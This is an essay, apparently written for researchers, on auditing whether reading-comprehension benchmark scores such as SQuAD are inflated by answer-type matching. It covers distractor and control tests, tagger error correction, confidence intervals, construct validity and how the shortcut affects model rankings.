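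The 1.1-point change is compatible with 32% availability. Availability is the score of a program that can't read, while the change depends on how much better the model does on type-unique questions than on the rest. A model that gets 90% right overall can't do much better than that on any group. Even if it got all 180 type-unique questions right, it would have 720 of the other 820 right (87.8%), so the change could not exceed 2.2 points.

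For the same reason, the 1.1 points do not measure inflation. If the model got all 171 answers by type matching and would have missed every one without it, its score without the shortcut would be 72.9%, an inflation of 17.1 points. If it got all 171 by reading, the inflation would be zero, but dropping the questions gives 1.1 points in both cases.

Answer length also complicates the comparison, because most of the 820 questions have non-entity answers, which tend to be longer. Suppose the model gets 335 of the 360 questions with rival candidates right (93.1%) and 394 of the 460 with untagged answers (85.7%). Its accuracy on type-unique questions is then 6.1 points higher than on all other questions, but only 1.9 points higher than on other entity questions, a difference too small to distinguish from zero with groups of this size. A better comparison would also match the groups on the number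 of words in the answer. Mikula and colleagues, who measure such gaps with repeated samples, recommend reporting the weaker group's score alongside the gap, because the gap can also shrink when a model gets worse on the easier questions.

### Step 3: add a rival and a control

To test reliance, the auditor writes two sentences for each of the 180 type-unique passages. One names a rival of the same type as the answer. The other is a control of equal length that names something of a different type. For "When did the school open?", the pair could be:

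> Rival: Lars Berg was born in 1934.
>
> Control: Lars Berg was born in Tromsø.

The model then answers each question twice, once with each sentence added.

| Passage | Right answers out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Original | 171 |
| With the control sentence | 160 |
| With the rival sentence | 135 |

The model loses 11 correct answers when any sentence is added, and another 25 when the name in that sentence is of the same type as the answer. Type therefore accounts for 25 questions, or 2.5 points of the whole score. Without the control, the auditor would have attributed all 36 lost answers to type and reported an effect of 3.6 points.

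But the 2.5-point drop comes from adding only one rival per passage. A model that guesses between two candidates is still right half the time, so 25 lost answers could mean it was guessing on about 50 questions. If so, with several rivals per passage and as many control sentences, the model should lose close to 50 answers. The test also leaves out the 360 questions that already had rivals, where knowing the type may still help the model.

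Qian, Zhao and Wu (2023), in *Merge Conflicts!*, used a similar contrast on GPT-3.5 and MPT-7B. They changed a fact the model knew, replacing the capital of the United States with either another city or something of the wrong type, such as an elephant. But the altered fact contradicts the model's knowledge, so their test measures whether the model accepts a false statement rather than how it chooses between two candidates in a passage.

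### Writing the added sentences

Unlike AddSent's distractors, the rival sentence should share no content words with the question. If the rival sentences resembled the questions more than the controls did, the 25 lost answers would partly reflect that resemblance. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models still lose accuracy as distractors become more similar to the question. In *The Distracting Effect* (2025), adding a strongly distracting passage next to the right one lowered language models' scores on Natural Questions by 6 to 11 points, and weakly distracting passages lowered them much less.

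Length and position should be controlled too. Ghaffari and colleagues padded all their records to a fixed length and put the right record equally often at the beginning, middle and end of the text. In this audit, both sentences of a pair should go in the same place, which should vary between passages.

The auditor should also read the wrong answers. If the rival caused the extra errors, most of them should be the planted name. In a separate test of GPT-4o, Ghaffari and colleagues found that every wrong answer was one of the decoy values in the text. A model that gives a different name from the original passage may just be less stable when the text changes.

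### People as a comparison

A second date can also make a passage harder for a careful human reader, so people should answer the edited passages too, with each person seeing only one version of a passage. If people get 5 fewer right with the rival date than with the control, we would expect a model that reads the passage to lose a similar number, which leaves about 20 of the model's 25 lost answers for the shortcut to explain.

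People can also catch edits that accidentally change the right answer. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) uses a language model to check whether the added text would alter the answer, which could serve as a first filter. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) had fourteen volunteers label new test items without seeing the intended answers, and kept only the items on which every label matched the intended one and nobody had raised a problem. That rule would be too strict here, because dropping every passage on which someone made a mistake would push the human score to 100% by construction and hide any real difficulty. It is better to drop a passage only if the edit made a second answer correct.

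### Tagger errors

Tagger errors can make the count of 180 too low as well as too high. For example, if the tagger marks "the US" and "US" as different entities, a type-unique question seems to have two candidates.

Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024), in *Annotation Errors and NER*, found and corrected errors in the boundaries or type of about 8% of the entities in OntoNotes 5.0, the largest English dataset for training taggers. Most corrections only moved a boundary, for instance by removing "the" or a possessive ending, and an auditor can avoid much of this problem by stripping these before counting. Wrong types were rarer, but they included churches labelled as organisations, which matters for "where" questions. When they trained spaCy on the original data, it reached an overall F1 of 89.7. Their figures imply about 94 for persons but about 63 for works of art, so counts for some types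 are much less reliable than for others.

The auditor can estimate the damage by checking a random sample by hand. Suppose that, of 240 questions, 40 are truly type-unique and the tagger flags 34 of them, a sensitivity of 85%. It also wrongly flags 10 of the other 200, which gives a specificity of 95%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula of 1978:

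true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 18% of questions flagged, the corrected share is (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.1625, or about 163 questions in 1,000 instead of 180. Specificity matters most because most questions are not type-unique. If the tagger wrongly flagged 18% of the questions that are not type-unique, the corrected share would be zero.

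The correction adds its own uncertainty. In this example, the 95% interval runs from roughly 12% to 20%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimate becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is small, as it is for a weak tagger. The error rates may also differ between datasets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies rates measured on comparisons involving AI reviewers to comparisons between human reviewers, and describes this as plausible but untested. Checking a new sample for each benchmark audit is safer.

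A corrected total doesn't show which questions the tagger got wrong. In the sample, 10 of the 44 flagged questions already had a rival, which suggests that about 41 of all 180 flagged questions do. Adding another rival to those passages should matter less, so the 25 lost answers may understate the effect. Whoever writes the new sentences has to read all 180 passages anyway, and can remove the wrongly flagged questions first.

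### "What" questions

Step 1 uses the type of the answer, but a guesser would have to work out the type from the question. For "what" and "which" questions, a guesser can do this only if the next noun names a type. The answer to "What did Krag design?" could be a building, a poster or a chair. If it is a named building, the tagger may count the question as type-unique even though its wording doesn't specify a building.

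Simple patterns won't identify the answer type for most questions. In *Boosting Question Answering by Deep Entity Recognition*, such patterns matched only 36% of the training questions, though they identified the type correctly in 95% of those matches. The system in *Question Answering over Unstructured Data without Domain Restrictions* applies no type filter when it can't determine the type, and an auditor could likewise give the guesser no credit for such questions.

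It helps to report the count both with and without "what" questions that have no clear answer type. Suppose 70 of the 540 tagged answers belong to such questions: 30 with one candidate, 20 with two and 20 with four. Leaving them out removes 30 + 10 + 5 = 45 expected correct guesses, and availability falls from 32% to 27.5%.

### Confidence intervals

The same 180 questions appear with both sentences, so the auditor should analyse the change on each question instead of treating 160 and 135 as separate results. Suppose the model is right only with the control on 32 questions and right only with the rival on 7. The difference is 25, and its standard error is:

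√(32 + 7 − 25² / 180) ≈ 6.0 questions

The 95% interval is about 13 to 37 questions, or 1.3 to 3.7 points of the whole score. Ignoring the pairing would widen it to 11 to 39. An audit of this size would probably miss an effect of only 10 questions.

The interval may be too narrow because questions about the same passage are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that adjusts for this and names SQuAD as a dataset that needs it. The adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP, another reading test, but added 10% on the high-school part of RACE. If it doubled the standard error here, the interval would run from about 2 to 48 questions.

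Miller's formulas assume a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. For a single group they recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval for 171 right out of 180 is about 91% to 97%. For paired or clustered questions they recommend Bayesian methods. *evalci* (2026), a software library, resamples whole passages to account for the clustering, but Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling methods also gave intervals too narrow in small samples. With 180 questions, the choice of method should matter little unless one end of the interval is near zero.

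If the auditor splits the results into enough groups, such as persons, dates and places, one will probably show an effect by chance, so the confidence intervals need a correction for the number of comparisons. Small groups can also make an effect look larger than the evidence warrants. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017), a model wrongly answered 2 of 14 unanswerable questions whose sentence contained a wrong candidate of the right type, and 1 of 26 whose sentence had no such candidate. The first rate is almost four times the second, but one different answer would have made the counts equal.

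### Models that write their answers freely

The candidate counts and edited passages also work for a language model that writes its own answers, but the scoring has to change because exact match gives "The school opened in 1911" zero when the reference answer is "1911". The auditor can ask the model for the shortest phrase copied from the passage that answers the question, or use a second model as a grader and check a sample of its decisions by hand. The auditor should not tell the grader which version of the passage the model received. The auditor should also count refusals separately, because an added sentence might make a model refuse more often without making it choose the rival.

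A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging its scores before calculating the error. He advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to reduce noise, since this can change the score itself. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging cut the standard error of a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 4% to between 1% and 2%. However, averaging reduces only the noise within each question, so asking 180 questions ten times each does not reduce the error that comes from having only 180 questions.

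Memorized answers are a bigger problem. A model that already knows when a famous school opened can ignore both the passage and the rival, so the audit will understate how much it relies on type when it doesn't know the answer. Asking the questions without the passage identifies some of these cases. Using new passages is safer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took theirs from Wikipedia articles and news pages written after 1 September 2026 and excluded any sentence that shared a run of 13 words with OLMo's public training data. An auditor could build type-unique questions from such passages and run all three steps on them, but the result would describe the model's behaviour on the new questions, not how much its score on the old benchmark is inflated.

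## What the shortcut implies for the validity of the score

An audit can estimate how much of a model's score depends on answer type, but whether the score is a good measure of reading comprehension depends on what people take it to mean. An F1 of 91 on SQuAD is enough to report how a model performed on that benchmark, but claiming that the model understands what it reads requires separate evidence.

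### From a score to a claim about comprehension

Psychologists faced this problem long ago with tests of personality and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety and reading comprehension are both constructs in this sense. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct.

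Construct validity becomes important when nobody accepts any single outcome or set of tasks as a full definition of the quality a test is meant to measure. An employer who uses a block-arranging test only to predict who will do well at a job doesn't need it, because all that matters is whether the prediction comes true.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation alone leaves nothing to interpret. Once someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations become relevant, such as that it measures academic ambition. If the scores are unrelated to social class and career aims, that explanation becomes much less plausible.

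SQuAD scores may reflect comprehension or type matching, the skill of finding names and dates near words from the question. Researchers use partial-input tests, distractors and comparisons between groups of questions to try to tell these two explanations apart.

Correlations between tests can help too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of the original criteria to language models. Convergent validity requires scores on tests of the same ability to agree, and discriminant validity requires the pattern of agreement to separate that ability from others. Scores on different reading datasets should therefore agree more closely with each other than with scores on a different task, such as entity tagging. Reading datasets only partly agree. When Štefánik and colleagues ranked ten SQuAD-trained models, the rankings on Natural Questions and SearchQA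 had little in common with those on the other datasets. However, ten models is a small sample, and the unusual formatting of the passages in those two datasets may partly explain the difference.

### What span selection leaves out and what it lets in

Messick (1994) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that content, criterion and construct validity are parts of one inquiry into what a score means and the consequences of using it, rather than separate and interchangeable kinds of validity. Testing theory in this tradition recognises two main ways a test can fail. It can leave out an important part of the ability it is meant to measure, which is called construct underrepresentation, or its scores can partly reflect something else, which is called construct-irrelevant variance.

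Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) point out in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that the span-selection format rules out questions about events or things that the reader has to infer. In their example story, a dog called Rover runs out into the rain, barks when he feels it and runs straight back inside. Any reader knows why he went back, but the closest span, "he felt the rain", omits that dogs tend to dislike getting wet and that it is dry indoors. Adding rival names to the passages would not fix this, because a dataset could have ten candidates of the right type for every question and still never test this kind of inference.

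Type matching can raise a score without any comprehension, so exact match may overstate comprehension on questions that ask for a date when the passage contains only one. Exact match also gives no credit for a correct answer that starts or ends in a slightly different place from the reference answer, so it may understate comprehension on questions with long answers.

### The argument that scores overstate comprehension

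The case against the scores has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A score shows comprehension only if the questions require comprehension.
2. Answer type is enough to answer many of the questions.
3. Models answer those questions by answer type.
4. Therefore, the score overstates how much the models comprehend.

The premise that the questions must require comprehension is too strong, because a test can be a good indicator of an ability it doesn't strictly require if the two go together in the group taking the test. A child who answers "1911" because it is the only date in the passage can probably read the sentence as well. Dunietz and colleagues similarly argue that we can assume a lot about what people must know to succeed on multiple-choice tests, but can't assume the same about a program. The argument can still be made with the weaker premise that a score is evidence of comprehension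 only to the extent that other explanations for it are unlikely. This is close to how Cronbach and Meehl treat the anxiety test.

A program that uses answer type together with nearby words can answer many questions. Answer type alone is enough only when there is a single candidate answer of the right type, which is the case for roughly 21% of SQuAD questions and a smaller share in other extractive datasets.

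The claim that models answer by type has the least support, because a model may not use a cue even when that cue is enough to answer the question. The evidence from SQuAD-trained models points more clearly to nearby question words than to answer type, and recent large language models have not been tested on this point. Anyone who applies the argument to a 2026 model is relying, for this premise, on evidence from models six to ten years older.

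Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a model could take the shortcut on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly by reading. The argument also needs the premise that the model would have got many of these questions wrong without the shortcut. In the invented audit, whether this premise held determined whether the score was inflated by 17 points or not at all.

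If 21% of SQuAD's questions are type-unique and the larger BERT, which scored 91.5 F1, would have missed all of them without the shortcut, its score would have been about 70. This puts a rough upper limit of 21 points on the effect of these questions. The real effect is probably much smaller, because a model that can answer most of the harder questions is unlikely to fail on all the easier ones. The limit does not include any help that answer type gives on questions with two or more candidates.

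### Is it a shortcut to know that "who" asks for a person?

Someone who didn't know that "who" asks for a person wouldn't understand the question, so it seems odd to count this knowledge against a model. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) propose two probabilities for judging cues like this. The probability of necessity is the chance that the right answer would change if the cue changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to an example without it would produce the answer in question.

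In a film review, the director's name scores low on both. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name leaves "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" just as positive. Removing the word "not", however, can reverse a sentence's meaning, although its presence alone doesn't settle that meaning. A good model should ignore the director's name, but it has to use "not" together with the words around it.

Joshi, Pan and He studied sentence classification, but question words seem to belong in the same category as "not", as features that are necessary but not sufficient. Changing "Who opened the school?" to "When did the school open?" changes the answer from "Anna Holm" to "1911", so the question word is necessary. It isn't sufficient here because the passage names four people, but it would be if the passage named only one. A model is therefore right to use the question word, and the problem is with passages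 where it needs nothing else.

The same distinction helps explain why type matching was so hard to train away. Joshi, Pan and He found that, for cues that are necessary but not sufficient, balancing the training data did not make a model perform equally well with and without the cue, and deleting the cue from the model's internal representation significantly harmed the model. BERT's lasting advantage on type-unique questions in experiments by Shinoda and colleagues fits this pattern.

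They also give a reason to be careful with tests built to defeat a cue. They tested RoBERTa on two sets of sentence pairs in which the two sentences shared most of their words but one did not follow from the other. RoBERTa was right on 93.6% of one set and 56.2% of the other, which depended on constructions, such as certain passives and adverbs, that were rare in the training data. A low score on such a test can reflect unfamiliar language as well as reliance on the cue.

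A related defence is that people use answer type too. In *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020) discuss a story in which a princess climbs out of a tower, wanders off and goes into a forest. They concede that a reader might answer "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" just by looking for a place. The tower is also a place, so the reader would need slightly more than that. This thought experiment doesn't show how often people read this way.

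Even if people constantly use the expected answer type to find answers, that would make the strategy natural, but it wouldn't make the question a better test. What matters is what happens when the strategy fails. A person can go back and read the sentence properly, which is presumably why distractors reduce people's accuracy far less than they reduced that of the models of 2017.

### The dispute over what counts as spurious

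Researchers usually call an unwanted cue "spurious", but they don't agree on what the word means. Schwartz and Stanovsky distinguish three uses. Some researchers call a cue spurious if it correlates with an answer for no good reason, as "cat" does with contradiction in one inference dataset. Others call it spurious if it doesn't carry over to new contexts. The strictest view is that every correlation between a single word and an answer is spurious. Answer type isn't spurious in the first sense, since there is a good reason why "who" questions have people for answers. It fits the second sense better, because a strategy that works in a paragraph with one date will fail in a paragraph with six.

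*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the strictest view. It argues that the meaning of a sentence comes from how its parts combine, so in a true test of language understanding no single feature should provide any information about the answer. If there are two possible labels, each should have a probability of 0.5 given any one word. "Amazing" usually signals a positive film review, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that a program for sorting reviews may as well use the word, but they object to using such data as evidence of understanding.

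They also show why datasets written by people will rarely meet this standard. Imagine that a writer draws examples from a perfectly balanced pool, but whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative example, the writer discards it with probability *r* and draws again. Among the examples that contain the word, the share of positive ones becomes:

P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − *r*)

This is 0.5 when *r* = 0 and 0.526 when *r* = 0.1. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't shrink it. After about 1,450 occurrences of the word, this small bias would be two standard errors away from balance. Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of words with detectable correlations in SNLI, a large inference dataset. The correlations also affected a trained model. When the input was a single word, words strongly tied to a label raised the model's probability for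 that label by 8 to 15 points more than weakly tied words did.

Applied literally, however, this standard would miss type matching. The shortcut combines the word "who" with the fact that a span is a person's name, and neither feature alone identifies the right answer. Gardner and colleagues admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and one could extend the ban to pairs of features. But the ban then begins to cover combinations that a reader has to use, which is the difficulty Schwartz and Stanovsky raised about balancing.

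Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that a word's correlation with the label is a poor guide to whether a model should use that word. The paper uses a toy language of short reviews such as "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" will correlate with praise, although replacing it with "movie" would not change the sentiment. Conversely, if exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, neither the negation nor the adjective will correlate with sentiment on its own, yet changing either would flip the sentiment. Correlations vanish only when the data are perfectly balanced, so nearly every word in a real dataset will correlate with the label.

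Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the task can distinguish harmful correlations from the rest. The harmful ones are those where changing the feature should not change the answer.

A more useful standard for extractive question answering is whether a model's answer changes when, and only when, the correct answer does. Moving the answer's sentence to the end of the passage normally shouldn't change the answer, so a model that relies on position is at fault. A model may rely on the question word, because changing "who" to "when" should change the answer. Adding an unrelated person to the passage shouldn't, and a model that switches to the new name is wrong on any reasonable account of reading. The rival sentences in the audit test for this error directly, so we don't have to decide whether answer type is spurious in general.

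### Benchmarks for finding facts

All of this assumes the benchmark is meant to measure comprehension. Someone who wants a program to look up opening dates may not care. Dunietz and colleagues accept that existing tasks may be good enough for applications that resemble them, such as a chatbot that looks up customers' questions in product documentation, and that datasets of real search queries are useful for answering common queries.

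In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, a user who only wants to find facts needs the benchmark to be a fair sample of the task and does not need a theory of comprehension. This answers much of the complaint about type matching, but the passages have to be representative as well as the questions. A product manual may contain dozens of numbers with units, so a program that did well on paragraphs with one number each could do badly there. The shortcut is harmless for fact-finding only if it works about as often in use as it did in the benchmark. The questions in Natural Questions are probably closer than SQuAD's to what users ask, since they come from real searches. But a user's documents may still contain more candidate answers of the right type than the passages in either dataset.

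### Defining comprehension before testing it

Anyone who wants to measure comprehension has to decide what it includes. Dunietz and colleagues complain that designers of reading tests mostly look for questions that seem hard, instead of asking what a reader should take away from the text. Harder texts don't reliably lead to harder questions either. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) collected 4,340 multiple-choice questions on passages from seven sources, ranging from children's stories to graduate admission tests, and found that neither the source nor the readability of a passage significantly affected how difficult the questions were.

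Dunietz and colleagues propose a list of what any reader should know after reading a story: where things are, what happens in what order, what causes what, and why the characters act as they do. Explanations have to include a contrast. For example, a reader should be able to say why Rover came in instead of staying out, and trace the reasons down to general facts, such as that most dogs dislike getting wet.

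A pilot study used 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, most of them in pairs that asked for the same information in different ways. Some wrong options contained words found near the question's words in the passage, which should have made simple matching less effective. XLNet, a language model from 2019, answered 37% of the questions correctly and got every version right in only 20% of the groups, although it had scored almost 82% on RACE itself. Two people averaged 96% and 93%. With two stories and one old model, the pilot tells us little about current models, but it does show that a model with a respectable benchmark score can do much worse on a stricter test using the same kind of text.

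Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa start from the psychology of human reading, which distinguishes three levels. A reader takes in the wording, connects the statements, and combines them with background knowledge into a situation model, a coherent picture of what the text describes. A reader can answer "Who climbed out of the castle?" from the wording alone. Working out where the princess went after escaping requires connecting sentences, unless the reader just looks for a place. "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" requires the situation model, and the text doesn't state the answer, which is that someone would soon catch the princess.

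They then go through Messick's six aspects of validity and consider evidence that test-takers reach their answers by the intended process the most important for reading tests. They suggest removing a feature from a question and checking whether people can still answer it. If they can, the question doesn't test understanding of that feature. They also suggest making questions depend on each other, so that a model must also say who escaped and where from before it gets credit for the forest. Linking questions this way would do less against type matching than it seems to, because "who" and "where" questions are the most open to it. The extra questions would need rival candidates of their own.

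Few benchmarks come close to this level of care. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact match was the most common scoring method, and 81% of the benchmarks used it at least in part. The reviewers' judgements are only moderately reliable, since agreement between pairs who coded the same paper was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

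They recommend separately measuring any skill that a task involves but the benchmark isn't meant to measure, so that readers can see how much it matters. This advice fits answer type well. For a span-selection dataset, it would mean publishing the score of a guesser that uses only the expected answer type next to the models' scores.

Bean and colleagues also apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid as a test of that subject. They are more cautious about treating it as evidence of logical reasoning. Similarly, SQuAD is a decent test of finding stated answers in a Wikipedia paragraph, and its weaknesses become serious mainly when someone presents the score as a measure of reading comprehension.

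### How span-based datasets are used now

SQuAD has had little room for improvement since 2019, when the larger BERT model already matched the higher of the two published human F1 scores. Many of the remaining errors probably reflect disagreement about where an answer starts and ends, so a one-point lead is very weak evidence of better comprehension.

The dataset is still important for training smaller, specialised models. According to Štefánik and colleagues, it remains the default training set for most of the popular question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The five popular models in their experiments together had more than 2.4 million monthly downloads in April 2025. These models also have a small measured reliance on matching entities, so the shortcut is still a practical concern for their users.

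Researchers who study large language models often use the datasets to build tests of something else. For example, Ju and colleagues built on SQuAD and TriviaQA to study memory, and *The Distracting Effect* used Natural Questions to study irrelevant search results. The recent tests of long texts described earlier, such as *MGAL*, use new material instead.

Type matching alone should help less in tests that use retrieval or long documents, because more text usually means more candidates of the right type. Figures for how often the shortcut is available in single paragraphs therefore don't carry over to these tests, unless the search step passes only one short paragraph to the model.

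### Whether inflated scores still rank models correctly

Many people use benchmark scores only to compare models. If the shortcut raises every score, the best reader might still come out on top.

This works if all the models use the shortcut equally. Suppose that 21% of questions are type-unique, that every model gets all of those right by type, and that a model can answer a share *c* of the others by reading. Then:

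score = 0.21 + 0.79 × *c*

The score always rises with *c*, so it ranks models correctly, but it shrinks the differences between them. Two models that can answer 60% and 90% of the other questions by reading would score 68.4 and 92.1, a gap of about 24 points instead of 30.

The shortcut can put models in the wrong order if they differ in how much they use it. A model that answers 85% of all questions by reading, and never matches types, scores 85. One that answers only 82% by reading but gets some of the rest right by matching types scores 85.8 and ranks higher. Rankings are therefore least reliable when scores are close. The results of Štefánik and colleagues fit this. Their rankings by score and by reliance on shortcuts mostly agreed about the weaker models, but on three of the five datasets from outside SQuAD, the model with the best score was not the one at the top of the shortcut ranking.

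### Consistent answers across variants

A stricter scoring method gives a model credit only if it is right every time on several versions of the same question. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues) applied this method to 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 families of four variants, which differ in names, clause order or picture details but keep the same task. The benchmark doesn't test span selection, but it shows how much the scoring method matters for current models.

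Each model answered every question six times. The result for a question is the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct. If the model was right *k* times, this is the number of ways to choose four from *k*, divided by 15. A single mistake therefore lowers the result from 1 to 5/15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of its four results, so one mistake on one variant reduces the family's score by two thirds.

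The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries but averaged 86% on the family score. The gaps between models also grew much wider. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on families. The order of the 18 models hardly changed, with only two neighbouring pairs swapping places, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who uses scores only to rank models. However, both scores come from the same answers, so some agreement was inevitable, and neither measures use of a shortcut.

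Most wrong answers (73%) came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture, rather than from errors in reading. The errors closest to a reading shortcut made up 8%. In these, the model either answered the familiar version of a question, such as by giving the textbook solution to a riddle after the writers had changed a key condition, or accepted a false premise.

The results also don't show that people are more consistent than the models, because nobody tested people on repeats or variants. On the original question in each family, people were right 90.8% of the time, below the top models' rate for single tries. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general.

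The same kind of scoring would suit the type-matching audit, with the control and rival sentences as the two variants. In the invented example, the model was right with both sentences on 128 of the 180 type-unique questions, or 71%, compared with 95% on the original passages. Part of the drop would be ordinary instability, which Kelly and colleagues found accounted for about half of the lost family credit. An auditor would still need the difference between the control and rival scores to tell how much of the drop is due to answer type.
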